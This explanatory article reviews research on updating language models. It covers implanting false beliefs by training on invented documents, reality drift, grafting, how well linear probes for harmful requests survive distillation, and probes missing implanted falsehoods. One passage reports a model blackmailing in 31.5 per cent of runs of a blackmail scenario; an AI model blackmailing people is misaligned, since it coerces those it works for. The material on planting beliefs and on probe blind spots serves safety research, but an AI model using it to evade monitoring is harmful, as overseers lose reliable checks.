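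The researchers tested how far each implanted claim spread by asking questions that didn't mention it. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Most implanted claims affected all three kinds of answer, though the most obviously false ones had less effect on practical tasks such as writing software. The gravity claim did affect some distant subjects, including the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

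These scores measure whether a change altered the answers it should alter. An answer that is right under both laws doesn't count for either, so the scores don't show whether the change also affected answers about the falling cup. To test that, a developer who changed a physical law would need a second set of questions whose answers should stay the same.

The gravity model was also inconsistent. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. People can fall back on an old concept when rushed, but the model's answers depended on how the request was worded. A developer who used only one of these requests would therefore have got the wrong impression of the model.

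Direct questions can also make a shallow change look like a deep one. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied the number of kinds. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. In another test, they began every document with a notice that its contents were false. The notice reduced the training's effect for the most obviously false claims but had little or no effect for the rest. So developers can't assume that a model will ignore training material that carries a warning.

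Training sometimes led a model to bring up the new claims where they weren't relevant. One group of invented documents claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials. After training on them, a model mentioned Relyvrio as an example when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced such mentions. Starting each invented document with a fixed marker, which the model saw but did not learn to write, reduced them further, because the model could then learn to bring up the claim mainly when the marker was present. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

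### Harry Potter becomes more real

Nutter and colleagues found that training on invented documents can also change how a model treats people and companies that the documents never mention. They call this reality drift. In their main experiments, the documents described AI systems with an unusual habit, such as bringing up animal welfare whenever they could, and referred to invented organisations as if these existed. The researchers then gave the model prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability it assigned to "real" as the next word.

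Training raised the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real from 1 to 55 per cent. For Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3 to 53 per cent. The model may have learned from the training documents that unfamiliar or fictional-sounding names often belong to real things. But the probability of one word is a narrow measure, and it doesn't show that the model would act as if Harry Potter were real.

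Training also weakened the model's preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, and fitted a probability P that it would prefer the first item in each pair. Their measure of decisiveness is the average of

|2P − 1|

This is 0 if the model is equally likely to choose either item, and 1 if it always chooses the same one. The score is the average multiplied by 100. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4. If every pair were equally hard, the model would have gone from choosing the favoured item 83 per cent of the time to choosing it 67 per cent of the time.

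Students who learn quantum mechanics seem to keep their tastes in art. The model, by contrast, became less consistent in its existing preferences, which is different from acquiring new ones. Decisiveness fell by about as much when Nutter and colleagues implanted ordinary false facts, so the loss was not simply caused by the documents' discussion of values such as animal welfare.

Developers normally train a model for public use in two stages. They first train it to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Researchers usually add their invented documents after both stages. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded how each weight changed, and added the same changes to the finished model, a method they call grafting. The table gives averages over five false claims, with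 every column on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Qwen3-14B | Answers matching the false claim | Capability tests | Gap between real and made-up names | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Finished model trained directly | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The grafted model and the one stopped earlier accepted the false claims about equally often, but the grafted model lost far less of everything else. So most of the damage came from how the researchers had put the claims in, rather than from the model accepting them.

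The most faithful comparison would train the model on the documents before the second stage and then complete that stage. The researchers did this with a smaller second stage than a company would use. The model treated the invented organisations as real, but its average probability for unrelated made-up names was only 5 percentage points higher than for a model trained without the documents. The probability was 50 per cent for the grafted model and 61 per cent for the one trained directly. In this experiment, then, a change could have little effect on unrelated names if the rest of the training came after it.

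Average scores can hide serious damage. In the same experiment, the directly trained model and its comparison model both averaged 38 on a set of tests covering general knowledge, science, following instructions and using software tools. On a separate test of school mathematics, the comparison model got 82 per cent right and the directly trained model got 3 per cent, although none of the invented documents was meant to teach it anything about arithmetic.

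Later training can also undo a change that worked. Nutter and colleagues tested a larger model, Nemotron Super, whose first stage of training had included documents describing good values. Before the second stage, which trained it to follow instructions, its developers had found that it never blackmailed anyone in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. After that stage, it did so in 31.5 per cent of runs, not far below the 37 per cent for a model trained without the documents. Developers therefore need to repeat their checks after each stage.

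### Do old probes still work?

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while processing a text, instead of asking it questions. A simple tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the text as having some property, such as being a harmful request. Training a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples, so developers would like to keep using the same one when they update the model.

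Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base. One was an instruction-tuned model, trained to hold conversations, and the other was a distilled model, trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The 450 test prompts used alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

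The score in the table is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, treating each layer's numbers as coordinates. The angles show how far this direction turned in the new model.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model (angle) | AUC on the instruction-tuned model (angle) |
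|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

An angle of 35° looks large, but it should cost a probe little. Suppose the totals for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

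AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, so the formula predicts about 0.886 for the old probe at 35.1°. The old probe did slightly better, with 0.897. In all four distilled models it kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that the probe ignores.

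Distillation had not turned the direction for harmful requests unusually far either. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and many of them turned by similar amounts. How far a direction turns is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and testing the probe itself is better.

A probe can need a new threshold even when its AUC is stable. Tsatsos also ran the probes on harmless requests that sound harmful, taken from another collection. The same probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these requests on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. The AUC measures how a probe ranks prompts against one another, so it can stay the same while all the scores rise and more of them cross the threshold. After an update, a developer would have to reset the threshold using harmless requests like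 those real users send.

Other tools of this kind have mostly kept working after fine-tuning too. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a layer's numbers into a large dictionary of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who used a base model's dictionary on the conversational version of Mistral-7B. They replaced a layer's numbers with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent, and one trained on the conversational model preserved 99.01 per cent. The same approach worked poorly for Gemma v1 2B. Andrey Galichin and colleagues later found that, in several model families, base dictionaries reconstructed conversational models 7 to 8 per cent less well. The old features were still relevant but became active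 in different patterns, so their labels may no longer be accurate.

Nutter and colleagues found a case in which a probe lost much of its accuracy. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then used them to distinguish real things from fictional ones. On the original Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC was 0.84. It fell to 0.65 after they trained the model directly on invented documents, and to 0.75 after grafting. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 or 0.83.

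Distillation and instruction tuning are not meant to change which requests count as harmful, but training on the invented documents taught the model to treat made-up things as real. The Qwen probe's score may therefore reflect a change in the model rather than the probe's failure to read it. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but training a new probe on the updated model would help. If the new probe separates real from fictional things well, the model still represents the difference and the old probe is out of date.

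A probe can at best detect what a model treats as true, which may be false. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the claims they had implanted. Except for the most obviously false claims, the probe mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. They also looked for any single direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one for most claims, but not for any false claim about events after the model's original training, or for three of the five about slightly earlier events. So a probe is least likely to catch the errors that people would also find plausible.

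### When a new concept changes the old ones

An update can add a concept instead of changing a fact, and this may alter how the existing concepts relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) introduces the idea with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat. The traveller knows two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole, and expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But on a round Earth, going down into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The traveller's rule holds only if depth stays the same, although depth is not part of the rule. The table owner's belief that wood has no gaps also depends on an unstated condition.

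The researchers define frustration by comparing signs. Let z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let s₁ and s₂ be the similarity of each to a third feature that the model uses but nobody has named. The three are frustrated if

sign(z) ≠ sign(s₁s₂)

and the strength of the frustration is |s₁s₂|. For the traveller, z is negative because the two distances usually change in opposite directions. Depth reduces both distances, so s₁ and s₂ are both negative as well. If they are −0.6 and −0.5, their product is +0.3, which has the opposite sign to z, so the strength is 0.3. The similarities give more weight to features that affect the model's decision in borderline cases. When the researchers left out this weighting, their score no longer distinguished a simulated round Earth from a flat one.

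They call frustration a contradiction, but the term is too strong. Two things can be negatively related to each other while a third is related to both in the same direction, as happens on the actual Earth. Frustration contradicts only the traveller's expectation that the two known concepts are enough.

The researchers tested the idea on models that estimate a few named concepts and then use only those estimates to reach an answer. One task was to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The two original concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the third was the intensity of the sentiment, which goes with both. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs. Its original concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the third was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the two original concepts were less frustrated in models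 that also had the third. Adding the third concept changed how the model represented the other two, although their labels and training examples were the same.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Both results have a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and come from ten rounds of training on overlapping data. The test treats the rounds as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. The researchers also trained separate models with two and three concepts, so they did not observe one model before and after an update. If the effect is real, a developer who adds "intensity" to a model should also retest "positive" and "negative", including how the two are related, because testing only the new concept would miss the rearrangement.

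### Definitions kept outside the model

Developers can avoid some of these problems by writing down an ontology and storing it outside the model. *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) describes a system that does this for analysing company data. Its three-part ontology lists the things the business deals with and how they are related, defines the business's measures, such as market share, and records where the data for each are stored. A language model uses these definitions to plan an analysis, and software checks the plan against the ontology before running anything on the database.

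When someone confirms that a definition is wrong, the system drafts a change to that entry. It then tests the draft on requests whose answers should change and others whose answers shouldn't, and adopts it only if both sets come out right. Editing one entry leaves the text of every other entry unchanged, whereas training a model on documents can't guarantee that the rest of what its weights encode stays the same. The edit can still alter answers that depend on the entry, so the system needs both sets of requests.

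Pan and colleagues tested updates on 22 confirmed corrections to an ontology for air quality data. They used 29 requests to score each of three things: whether the system now gets the original problem right (correction), whether it also handles related requests (generalisation), and whether it still gets right what it got right before (preservation). In two of the alternatives they tested, the language model received the feedback as text, either in its original form or as notes a model had written about it.

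| Method | Correction | Generalisation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.4% | 17.2% | 75.9% |
| Feedback supplied as text | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Feedback turned into notes | 89.7% | 89.7% | 86.2% |
| AgentOnto update | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The system whose ontology was not updated kept only 22 of its 29 earlier correct answers, because the language model gave different results when it ran the same requests again. Without this comparison, a developer could blame an update for failures that would have happened anyway. It therefore helps to run the tests several times before changing a model, to see how much the answers vary without any change.

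AgentOnto's perfect scores are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A system that failed 10 per cent of the time would still get all 29 requests right in about one trial out of 20. The test covers only one subject, and each correction identified the entry that was wrong. The problem in the bird experiment is harder to correct because a language model has no labelled entry for the current century.

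Written definitions aren't enough if the language model can ignore them. In another test, Pan and colleagues gave a model the ontology as text and let it write its own database queries. It handled 51 per cent of requests correctly, compared with 96 per cent when software also checked each plan and turned it into a query. Even with these checks, the model has to interpret each request. If a company replaces it with a newer model, the written definition of market share stays the same, but the new model may apply it to different requests.
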